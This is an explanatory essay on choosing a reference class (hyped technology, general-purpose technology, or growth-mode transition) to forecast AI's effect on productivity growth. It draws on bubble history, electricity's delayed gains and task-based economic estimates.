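# Hype, Electricity or Industrial Revolution: Choosing a Reference Class for AI's Impact

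## What a reference class is, and the three proposed for AI

Reference class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from the record of similar past cases, which are called the reference class. Economists and forecasters who have used this method to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy have reached very different answers, largely because they disagree about which past cases AI resembles. Some compare it with technologies that drew great excitement before anyone knew what they were worth. Others compare it with electricity, which changed most industries over several decades. A third group compares it with the arrival of farming and of industry, after which the world economy grew much faster. Depending on the comparison, AI's effect could be almost too small to find in national statistics, or so large that the world economy doubles in less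 than three years.

### Forecasting from past cases

A family in the United States has a permit to build a house and wants to know when it can move in. It could add up the weeks for each step in the plan, or it could look up how long houses take. The National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026), which draws on a Census Bureau survey, gives an average of 8.8 months from permit to completion. The family can start from that number before it knows anything about the soil or the builder. With the full data, it could also calculate a base rate, such as the share of houses that took over a year. A base rate is the share of cases in a class that had a given outcome, or how often an event occurred per unit of time or growth.

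In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained why people tend to skip the second approach. They separated case data, which is evidence about the particular case, from base-rate data, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. Planners rely on the case data and so finish late, an error Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. One of their examples is a building that will be ready on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a one-in-ten chance, the chance of avoiding them all is only 35%. Someone who asks how long such projects usually last doesn't need to list the mishaps, because past durations already include the delays they caused.

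Kahneman ran into the problem himself in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli schools. As he recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the members each wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses centred on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this and had still guessed about two years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and the book went unused. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on comparable teams a fluke. He defends the method on the more general ground that a well-chosen class at least shows roughly where the answer lies.

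Forecasting from the details of the case at hand is now called the inside view, and forecasting from past cases of the same kind is called the outside view. The 1977 report used the terms "internal" and "external" approach. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo were using the term "inside view" by the time of *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993).

A forecaster can use both. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the class average and moving towards the expert's own estimate, but only as far as such estimates deserve:

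forecast = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, with 0 for useless estimates and 1 for perfect ones. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies and books of its kind average 4,000. If the editor can pick the better seller out of two manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 0.6, and the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If ρ is zero, the forecast is the class average. Few people, if any, have a tested record of predicting how a new technology will affect economic growth, so a modest forecaster would set ρ low for AI. The forecast would then stay close to the class average, so the choice of class would largely determine it.

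Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned the outside view into a budgeting procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how to find a class of similar finished projects, work out the spread of their results, and place the new project within that spread. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this with 172 road projects for Britain's Department for Transport. A road planner who accepts an even chance of overspending should add 15% to the estimated cost, and one who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should add 32%. For rail, the figures are 40% and 57%. The engineering firm Ove Arup soon applied the rail figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated about £320 million, including a 25% margin. The outside view gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

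Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view will usually beat the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. He also grants that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond anything on record, and that finding a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both problems may well apply to AI.

There is some evidence from forecasting more generally that comparison classes help. The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that, of the principles the project taught its volunteers, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. But Kokotajlo wonders whether questions with a good comparison class are simply easier. The questions were also mostly about political events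 less than a year away, whereas the dispute over AI and growth is about decades.

### One case, several classes

The survey that gave the family its figure of 8.8 months also gives averages for other groups of houses. Houses that owners built for themselves took 14.3 months on average, and houses built for sale took 7.4. Houses in New England took 13.5 months, and houses in the South Atlantic states took 7.6. A family building its own house in Georgia therefore belongs to both the owner-built class, which averages 14.3 months, and the South Atlantic class, which averages 7.6. Both averages are correct. The reference class problem is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event determines which to use.

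Textbooks usually illustrate reference classes with a person's lifespan. A boy born in the United States in 2024 has a life expectancy of 79.0 years as an American and 76.5 as an American male, according to the National Center for Health Statistics (2026). If he takes up smoking, he joins another group. *Comparison of all-cause mortality risk factors in a population-based cohort study* cites research on 1.48 million adults in four countries in which men who smoked lived about 13 years less than men who never had. The differences persist late in life. A 60-year-old White American man has a 14.5% chance of dying within ten years, according to *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status*, but if he smokes, he also belongs to a group whose chance is 27.3%.

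Narrowing a class makes its members more similar to the case at hand but leaves fewer of them. Narrowing works for smoking because the second set of figures rests on 954,029 people, enough to show that smoking matters and by how much. But if we add the man's town, his diet and his parents' ages at death, the class soon contains only him. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same trade-off in publishing. An editor could compare a new book with all hardcover novels, which gives plenty of data on books that may have little in common with it, or with the author's earlier books, which are more similar but few. Flyvbjerg advises choosing a class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison. That leaves a good deal to judgment, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that identifying the right class "involves both art and science".

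The British transport figures show how much the choice of reference class can matter. Guided buses on wheels are classed as roads, and guided buses on tracks are classed as rail. A promoter who wants to be 80% certain of covering the cost must add 32% to the budget for a bus on wheels and 57% for one on tracks.

Philosophers and forecasters have suggested rules for choosing a class but have not agreed on one. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem of choosing a class recurs under all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. If he is right, a forecaster cannot avoid it by changing the definition of probability.

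AI is harder to classify than the smoker. Statisticians know to take the man's smoking into account because they can compare him with hundreds of thousands of other people. Nobody has a comparable record of technologies that would show which features determine their effect on growth. The proposed classes are also small, and the one that implies the largest change has only two well-known members.

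### The three comparisons

A hyped technology is one that drew great expectations and investment before its value was known, whether or not it later delivered. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, count two "AI winters", periods when interest in AI fell away, one after the enthusiasm that began in the 1950s and one after a second wave in the 1980s. A forecaster who starts from this class asks how often excitement on this scale has led to lasting value.

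A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, since it made light bulbs, telephones and much else possible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also mention the steam engine, semiconductors and computers. Economists often think the productivity gains from such technologies arrive late, because getting full use out of them requires many other inventions. Forecasters who put AI in this class expect a real gain, spread over decades.

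A growth mode is a long period, such as the farming era or the industrial era, in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. A growth-mode transition is a change to a much faster mode. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, observes that growth has accelerated markedly at least twice in the past 10,000 years, and that hardly anyone foresaw it either time. On this comparison, AI could bring another such acceleration. The idea has also shaped the vocabulary of AI forecasting. In 2016, the researcher Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

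The classes overlap. Steam power was a general-purpose technology that also helped start the industrial era, and a technology that attracts hype may later deserve it. So calling AI a general-purpose technology, or pointing to the hype around it, does not rule out comparing it to the Industrial Revolution.

### Three bands of outcome

Comparing the forecasts requires a common measure. Economists usually measure what technology adds by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. An economy can produce more because people work more hours or because firms install more machines, and productivity growth is what remains after subtracting both:

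growth of output = growth of productivity + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

α is capital's share of income, often put at about a third. If output grows by 2.5% in a year while capital grows by 3% and hours worked by 1%, the extra inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of that growth and productivity for the remaining 0.8.

The possible effects of AI then fall into three main bands:

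- Band A: AI adds less than 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.
- Band B: AI adds between 0.3 and 1.5 points a year, for a decade or more.
- Band C: explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by 30% a year or more.

The cut-offs are conventions. Nothing much changes at exactly 0.3 points, but effects below that line would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, while effects above it would add up to something large.

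Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. At a growth rate of g a year, an economy doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Dividing 70 by the percentage works well for low rates but gives too short a time for high ones. The table starts from 2.5% a year, because Roodman treats growth at or below that rate as the reasonable inside view of this century, before taking any outside view into account. It then adds AI's contribution in percentage points.

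| Growth of world output per year | Where it falls | Doubling time | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | No effect from AI | 28 years | 2.1 times |
| 2.8% | Border of A and B | 25 years | 2.3 times |
| 3.5% | Within B | 20 years | 2.8 times |
| 4.0% | Top of B | 18 years | 3.2 times |
| 10% | Between B and C | 7 years | 17 times |
| 30% | Bottom of C | 2.6 years | 2,600 times |

Adding the points one for one is a simplification, because higher productivity also makes investment more worthwhile. With α at a third, each extra point of productivity growth eventually adds about 1.5 points of output growth. Even so, the top of band B is less than 5% growth a year, a doubling time of about 15 years.

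That leaves a wide gap between B and C, and none of the three classes points to an outcome inside it. A disappointing technology leads to band A. Technologies like electricity lead to band B, or to A if the gains are small or slow. The past growth-mode transitions were too big to lead to the gap. By Roodman's account, the earliest doublings of world output may have taken millennia, while the latest took from 2000 to 2019. If two accelerations produced that change, each cut the doubling time by a factor of ten or so on average, and perhaps by much more. Cutting a 28-year doubling time by a factor of ten gives 2.8 years, which is already at the edge of band C.

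Growth could still fall in the gap. Someone might predict that the world economy will grow by 10% a year, for example, from a detailed account of which jobs AI can do and what slows it down, but that would be an inside view. The gap also makes averages misleading. A forecaster who thinks 3.5% and 30% are equally likely, and reports the mean of about 17%, is predicting a growth rate that neither comparison supports. Giving a probability for each band is more informative.

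## AI as a hyped technology

Forecasters who treat AI as a hyped technology think it will probably disappoint. In the strongest version of their view, investors lose a lot of money and AI adds less than 0.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth (band A). But investors can lose money on a technology that later changes the world, and there is much better evidence about how often investors lose money than about how often technologies fail.

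### The case for disappointment

The economist Gary Smith (2025) makes both predictions. "I cannot envision LLMs becoming as important as the Internet," Smith wrote of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. One reason was that few people will pay for an unreliable product when mistakes are expensive. Another was that many chatbots are about as good as ChatGPT and cost little or nothing, so customers will never pay the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to justify the spending. Smith's doubts about reliability concerned the models of early 2025, which have improved a great deal since, but the argument about competition would hold even if the models never made a mistake.

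Some estimates put spending on AI infrastructure as high as $800 billion a year, according to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026). One critic in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment said that language models cost five to ten times their revenue. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX's Record IPO Tests the Limits of Narrative Driven Valuation* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026). When SpaceX went public that June, it told investors that the market for AI computing in orbit could be worth $26.5 trillion, more than China's yearly output.

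Suppliers may also be funding some of the demand. The economist Servaas Storm, who expects the spending boom to end soon, writes about circular financing, in which companies fund the customers who buy from them. In October 2025, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies technology bubbles, pointed to a partly circular deal between OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Tech Brew interviewed Odlyzko and two other experts on past technology booms for *What history tells us about an AI bubble*, and all three thought AI was in a bubble.

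AI has also disappointed before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could within 20 years. Progress fell far short, and after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field in 1973, the British government cut its funding. In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The systems were expensive to maintain and worked only on narrow tasks, and by the end of the decade funding had fallen again. These two downturns are known as the AI winters. A forecaster who counted only these earlier AI booms would find that both ended in a bust. But researchers kept working on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, through both winters, and Simon may have been wrong only about the date.

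Unlike in those two booms, customers are now paying a lot. The journalist Derek Thompson lost confidence in 2026 that AI was a bubble, as revenue climbed. Stripe, which processes payments for thousands of companies, has reported that AI companies' revenue is growing faster than that of any earlier generation of companies it has seen. That weakens Smith's argument, although revenue could still fall short of the spending.

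### How often major technologies boom and bust

We can't learn how common bubbles are by studying only famous ones. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business professors Goldfarb and Kirsch give the example of a horse breeder who learns that most Triple Crown winners ate plenty of oats. The breeder might start feeding oats to every horse, without noticing that the last-place horses ate them too. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore wanted a set of technologies that investors might have speculated on, whether or not they did.

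*Bubbles and Crashes* takes 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from the literature on long waves, the theory that economic activity rises and falls over several decades as big technologies spread. It then tests its conclusions on 30 more recent technologies, such as the internet and laparoscopic surgery. People who describe it as a study of 88 innovations are adding the two samples together.

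Goldfarb and Kirsch call a large rise and fall in share prices a boom and bust episode. They call it a bubble only if many novice investors came in and a recognisable story went with it. They identify four factors that make a bubble more likely:

- Uncertainty about who will make money and how. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the profits from radio would come from broadcasting or from selling the sets.
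- Companies that are a pure bet on the technology, with shares that the public can buy.
- A story that brings investors round to the same belief. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public.
- Novice investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000.

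There can be no bubble without some uncertainty and something to buy, but even all four factors together don't guarantee one.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) provides the best estimate of how often prices boom and bust. It examined the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in 73% of cases, or about 37. It counts any rapid rise and later fall as a bubble, which is what Goldfarb and Kirsch call boom and bust. With only 51 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 59% to 83%.

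AI probably belongs near the top of that range or above it, because it would score high on the three traits that Sorescu and colleagues linked to larger bubbles: how radical the innovation was, how much the public knew about it, and how much it raised the value of other products, as the smartphone did for apps. Public awareness also made a bubble more likely, according to *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

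AI also has the four factors. Kirsch calls SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, the first new AI lab whose shares the public can buy. Anthropic followed in November 2026 and was soon worth $1.5 trillion. The story accounts for much of SpaceX's price. Its market value reached about $2 trillion in June, but the research firm Morningstar valued its rocket and satellite internet businesses at about $780 billion, which leaves some 60% resting on hopes for AI. The historian David Sicilia, another of Tech Brew's three experts, has noticed less experienced investors joining in. Goldfarb and Kirsch do not go as far as calling SpaceX a bubble, but they suggest watching whether it meets its target of putting AI satellites into orbit by 2028.

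### Losing money and failing to matter

Investors in a successful technology can do very badly. A share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio company, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch also reconstructed the price of American Bell, the telephone company, from old Boston newspapers. The table compares these two shares with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index during the dot-com boom. The figures exclude dividends and are not adjusted for inflation.

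| Investment | Before the boom | Peak | After the bust | Buyer before the boom | Buyer at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bell | $145 (1881) | $296 (1883) | $150 (1884) | +3% | −49% |
| RCA | $43 (1926) | $568 (1929) | $15 (1932) | −65% | −97% |
| Nasdaq index | 1,005 (1995) | 5,132 (2000) | 1,185 (2002) | +18% | −77% |

Share prices after the bust were a poor guide to the future of the telephone, radio and the internet. RCA's share price, adjusted for dividends, did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when the company was making most of its money from television, but radio had spread around the world in the meantime.

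Telephone share prices followed news about competitors and patents more than news about the telephone itself. In 1879 investors would pay only $50 for shares with a face value of $100 in National Bell, American Bell's predecessor. Then National Bell and the telegraph company Western Union agreed to stay out of each other's business, and within months the last batch of shares sold for $600 each. Lawsuits over its patents may have caused American Bell's later fall in price. After the Supreme Court upheld the patents in 1887, the price recovered to between $200 and $230. By 1889 investors who had bought in 1881 had gained at least 38%, but those who had bought at the 1883 peak were still down at least 22%.

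People who invest early in a new technology often do well. Sorescu and colleagues found that shares of the innovating companies beat the market on average between the start and end of a bubble, so RCA's early buyers were unlucky. The saying that investors lose money on new technologies is mostly true of those who buy late.

Stock prices might even crash because a technology is succeeding. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) model a new technology whose productivity is uncertain at first. While few companies use it, investors can spread the risk by holding other shares. As it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, the risk affects everything they own, so they demand a higher return, which pushes prices down. In this model, a boom and bust can happen even when investors are rational and the technology is good, and nobody can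 predict the bust. Pástor and Veronesi find support for the model in the spread of American railways before 1861 and of the internet after 1992.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026) dispute this in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They show that in the standard version of the model, a bubble appears only if companies must decide on a date fixed in advance whether to adopt the technology. If companies can adopt it whenever they choose, the model no longer naturally produces bubbles. They also did not find the pattern that the mechanism should have left in dot-com share prices. The model is therefore weak support for treating a fall in AI shares as a sign of success, but the history of radio and the internet still shows that a technology can succeed after its shares fall.

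A bubble can also help a technology develop. Companies usually keep only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it than would be best for society. Morck (2021) suggests that stock market manias may partly make up for this by channeling large sums into new technologies, even though many investors lose money. Quinn and Turner, in *The Bubble Triangle*, cite the venture capitalist William Janeway, who argues that several useful technologies would not have been developed without bubbles. Odlyzko says that after Britain's railway mania collapsed in the 1840s, investors complained bitterly but traffic kept growing.

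A crash sometimes holds back the technology too. London had a bubble in electric lighting companies in 1882. After it burst, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that held back electric lighting. Much of London still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it. The AI winters also slowed research by cutting off its funding. A crash in AI shares could therefore reduce AI's effect for some years, perhaps from band B to band A for a decade, without showing that the technology was worthless.

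Some economists expect AI to be both a bubble and a success. In a conversation published in Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" and also thinks it is likely to raise productivity significantly. In Doctorow (2023), *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the writer Cory Doctorow had no doubt that AI was a bubble, but distinguished technology bubbles that leave something behind from those that leave nothing. The dot-com crash left cheap servers and office space, and Doctorow also credits the boom with training many people from the arts and humanities as programmers. He adds that it can be hard to tell which kind of bubble you are in until it pops.

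### Hype as evidence about the technology

Excitement about a technology depends partly on factors unrelated to what it can do. In 1879, the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps, an early kind of electric light. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and mostly kept their shares. Small investors had no easy way to buy in, and there was no bubble. The same lamps then went to London, where the stock exchange listed small companies and let people trade for two weeks before paying. Electric lighting shares boomed in the spring of 1882, and in mid-May the company that held the British rights lost £600,000 of its value in three days.

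Goldfarb and Kirsch also found important technologies that hardly anyone speculated on. They found no boom and bust around the laser or polyester, and no speculation in insulin, which transformed the treatment of children with diabetes. Since useful technologies appear both with and without hype, the hype around AI is weak evidence of how useful it will be.

Defenders of the hype view can answer that they use hype to judge the forecasts. The people who predict enormous gains from AI are often selling it or have invested in it, and their story is more attractive when nobody can check it. Hype is then a reason to set ρ low in Kahneman and Tversky's formula. This is right, but a low ρ helps only if the class average is known, and for hyped technologies it isn't.

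Critics' predictions need the same discount. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a 2019 interview, Goldfarb was already sure that a bubble was forming in machine learning, the branch of AI that includes today's models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been warning about the limits of language models since 2019 and about a possible bubble since 2023, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 Lee Vinsel, the third of Tech Brew's experts, thought the bubble might already be deflating, but SpaceX's share sale, the largest in history, came eight months later. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, so these warnings may turn out to be right, but anyone who acted on Goldfarb's would have avoided AI investments for more than seven years.

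Statistical tests of share prices don't settle whether AI is hyped either. Maghyereh and Awartani (2025), in *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector*, identified several bubble episodes in leading American AI companies, some between 2020 and 2022 and others after 2023. But prices can also rise sharply because a technology really has raised the profits companies can expect, and it is hard to tell such a rise from a bubble using prices alone.

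### How many hyped technologies come to nothing

The 73% figure is about share prices. There is no equally good figure for how often a hyped technology fails to matter, because both studies started with innovations that someone had already judged to be major. Those would rarely include a technology that drew great excitement and then vanished.

If historians record lasting technologies more often than failed ones, their books could greatly understate how often hyped technologies fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 technologies are heavily hyped, and that 40 last and 60 disappear. If historians record nine in ten of the lasting technologies and one in ten of the others, their books will contain 36 successes and 6 failures. A reader would conclude that about 14% of hyped technologies fail, when the true share is 60%.

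A list made at the time would avoid this problem. The consultancy Gartner has published yearly charts of hyped technologies since the 1990s, so one could check how many entries on an old chart came into wide use. The result would still depend on how Gartner picks the entries, which it renames, merges and drops from year to year. A narrow entry, such as a type of software, may also fail while the broader idea behind it succeeds. The result would also depend on how long one waits, since neural networks would have counted as a failure for several decades.

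Even technologies that last rarely move national productivity. The 58 innovations in Goldfarb and Kirsch's main sample include the automatic watch, nylon hosiery and phototypesetting, a way of setting type with light. To reach band B, a technology has to add at least 0.3 points a year for ten years, or about 3% of output by the end. In the United States, where yearly output is about $30 trillion, that would be roughly $900 billion a year. It is a matter of judgment how many of the 58 had an effect that large. If five did, 91% of the class belongs in band A, and if ten did, 83% does. None produced explosive growth. Including forgotten technologies would raise band A's share further, since they would all belong there.

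A forecaster who knew only that AI was a much-hyped innovation would therefore give band A a probability of perhaps 85% to 95%. This forecast could come true even if AI succeeded, because AI could be as useful as antibiotics, which are also in the sample, and its effect could still be hard to find in the productivity statistics.

AI is an unusual member of this class, though, because few technologies have ever attracted so much money. Apart from the housing boom of the 2000s, Goldfarb and Kirsch treat four booms as having defined their eras: the railway mania, the boom of the 1920s, the electronics boom of the 1960s and the dot-com boom. The main technologies in all four, including radio in the 1920s, lasted. Booms of this size are hard to forget, so forgotten failures should distort this record less than they would a record of small booms. But four cases are very few. A common correction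 is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives AI a five in six (83%) chance of lasting.

Narrowing the class this way makes the outlook for AI much less pessimistic. It also shifts the comparison toward general-purpose technologies, since economists usually count railways, electronics and the internet among them.

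## AI as a general-purpose technology

The forecast that AI will bring a real gain spread over decades is based on measured productivity, unlike the forecast that AI will disappoint, but the measurements cover only a few technologies.

### The criteria, and whether AI meets them

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the three usual criteria for a general-purpose technology: it is widely used, it steadily improves, and it leads to further inventions. The electric motor meets all three, since it spread from factories to homes and railways, became smaller and cheaper, and made the refrigerator and the power drill possible. In *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), the US National Science Board explains how such technologies can sustain growth. Better motors make it worthwhile to invent appliances, and demand for appliances makes it worthwhile to improve motors.

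AI clearly keeps improving. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) cites research showing that the computing power of language models had doubled every nine to ten months since 2016, and that the cost of computing was falling by about 22% a year. Reliability has improved more slowly. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compared models that leading companies had released over about two years. Their accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and noticing mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

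AI also seems likely to become pervasive, though economists' estimates of the share of work tasks in rich countries that it could speed up or take over range from 18.5% to 68%. It is already leading to other inventions. Companies have built coding agents on top of language models, and Google DeepMind's GNoME has produced candidates for new materials, which laboratories must still make and test.

Trajtenberg returned to the subject in *AI as the next GPT* (2017), where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, and concluded that AI had the potential to become one in the foreseeable future. The case is stronger now. But the criteria don't cover the size or timing of the gains, so forecasters have to estimate those from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies.

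### Why the gains come late

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had spread through the economy without any visible effect on productivity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, David wrote, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He attributed this to how factories worked.

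A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft running through the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Similar machines had to stand side by side along the shaft, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shaft. The machines stayed where they were, and owners saved little.

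In the 1910s, electric wiring and smaller motors let factory owners give each machine its own motor. They could then remove the shared drive shaft and arrange the machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. But this meant redesigning the factory, so owners whose old buildings still worked had good reason to wait.

Workers in the new factories also had more autonomy, so companies had to change how they hired and trained them. No one knew in advance how best to organise such a factory, so each industry had to experiment.

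National statistics show little during this period, partly because companies pay for the redesign before they benefit from it, and partly because the early users are a small part of the economy. Suppose that a new technology cuts costs by a fifth in industries that produce 3% of output. The whole economy gains only 0.6%, or 0.02 percentage points a year if the change takes 30 years. Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts explained this way why steam's gains arrived late.

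Narayanan sees the same mistake in the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers, since an electric engine on the old shaft was also a drop-in replacement. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work in software. Even if AI did all of it instantly, a programmer whose job was otherwise unchanged could produce at most one and a half times as much as before. Larger gains would require changes to the other two-thirds, such as deciding what to build and making sure it works for the customer.

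### The size and timing of past gains

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity, and that the effects of steam and electricity came after a substantial lag. The table gives rough sizes and dates. The figure for steam comes from Crafts's 2004 paper on British growth, and the figures for electricity and computers from Aghion and Bunel. All three are in percentage points of labour productivity growth (growth in output per hour worked).

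| Technology | Possible starting date | When gains became clear | Addition to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1776, James Watt's first commercial engines | After 1830 | About 0.35 points, 1850–1910 |
| Electricity, Europe | 1882, Edison's power station | 1920s | 1.3 points, 1921–1932 |
| Computers, United States | 1971, the first microprocessor | Late 1990s | 0.8 points, 1996–2007 |

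The figures for electricity and computers are generous because they credit each technology with the whole acceleration in productivity growth, whatever else was going on. Aghion and Bunel subtracted growth before each wave from growth during it. For electricity, European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, a gain of 1.3 points. For computers, growth in the United States rose from 1.4% to 2.2%, a gain of 0.8 points. The steam figure counts only what steam contributed. Estimates for the computer boom also depend on the years and the measure of productivity used, and another common figure is 0.65 points.

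Both accelerations ended. European growth fell back to 1.4% a year between 1933 and 1938, and American growth fell to 1.0% between 2008 and 2017, but the gains remained. An extra 0.8 percentage points a year for 12 years leaves output per hour about 10% higher than it would have been, and an extra 1.3 points leaves it about 17% higher.

Dividing these figures by 1.5 roughly converts them into total factor productivity, the measure used for the bands. This gives about 0.9 points a year for electricity and about 0.5 for computers, both in band B. Steam, the technology people most associate with the Industrial Revolution, comes to a little over 0.2, which is in band A and would have been hard to detect in the statistics.

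The lags seem to shrink with each technology, but this depends on when we start counting. They fall from more than 50 years for steam to about 40 for electricity and 25 for computers. If we count from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, the lag for computers was about 50 years and the trend disappears.

### Carrying the figures over to AI

Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for about a decade if it resembles electricity in Europe, and 0.8 if it resembles American computing. Either would be a large change for France, whose potential productivity growth is about 0.5% a year. They expect the effect to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares a temporary boost of this kind to the one from the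 light bulb.

The timing is harder to carry over from electricity to AI. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning gained ground, and add the 30 years that electricity took. Writing in 2024, they therefore expected the gains within a few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would delay the gains until the early 2050s. The history of electricity can't settle which date is right, because machine learning and ChatGPT are both reasonable equivalents of the power station.

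Aghion and Bunel also made a second estimate, which uses no history at all. It follows a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who starts from the tasks that people do at work. The gain in total factor productivity over ten years is the product of four numbers:

gain = share of output from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost of those tasks

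| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel's main case |
|---|---|---|
| Output from exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The results differ almost tenfold, although no input differs by much more than threefold. The biggest disagreement is over exposure. The 19.9% comes from a study of whether AI can greatly shorten particular tasks, and the 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The 23% comes from research on computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50% by assuming that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year. Across the plausible values for each input, their formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 points.

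Acemoglu's forecast falls well inside band A, but his formula probably misses much of what made electricity valuable. It adds up savings on tasks that people already do, the way they do them now. Someone who had applied it to factories in 1900 would have counted the savings from replacing the steam engine and missed the assembly line. The formula also leaves out new products and, as Aghion and Bunel point out, the automation of research. But they also warn that a few dominant companies may hold back competition and so reduce the gains.

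Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also build their estimates from tasks, adding assumptions about how quickly companies will adopt AI and how gains in one industry reach others. Their earlier paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for total factor productivity, or 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts the labour productivity gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 for countries such as Italy and Japan, where conditions are less favourable.

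Other forecasts vary more widely. Cunningham (2025) lists one of 0.15 points from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and one of almost 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs for the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. Haskel and Corrado found a range from 0.12 to 3.5 points of labour productivity growth a year. Haskel has also estimated AI's contribution from recent trends in investment in software and other intangible assets. MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk by Haskel, reports that this estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

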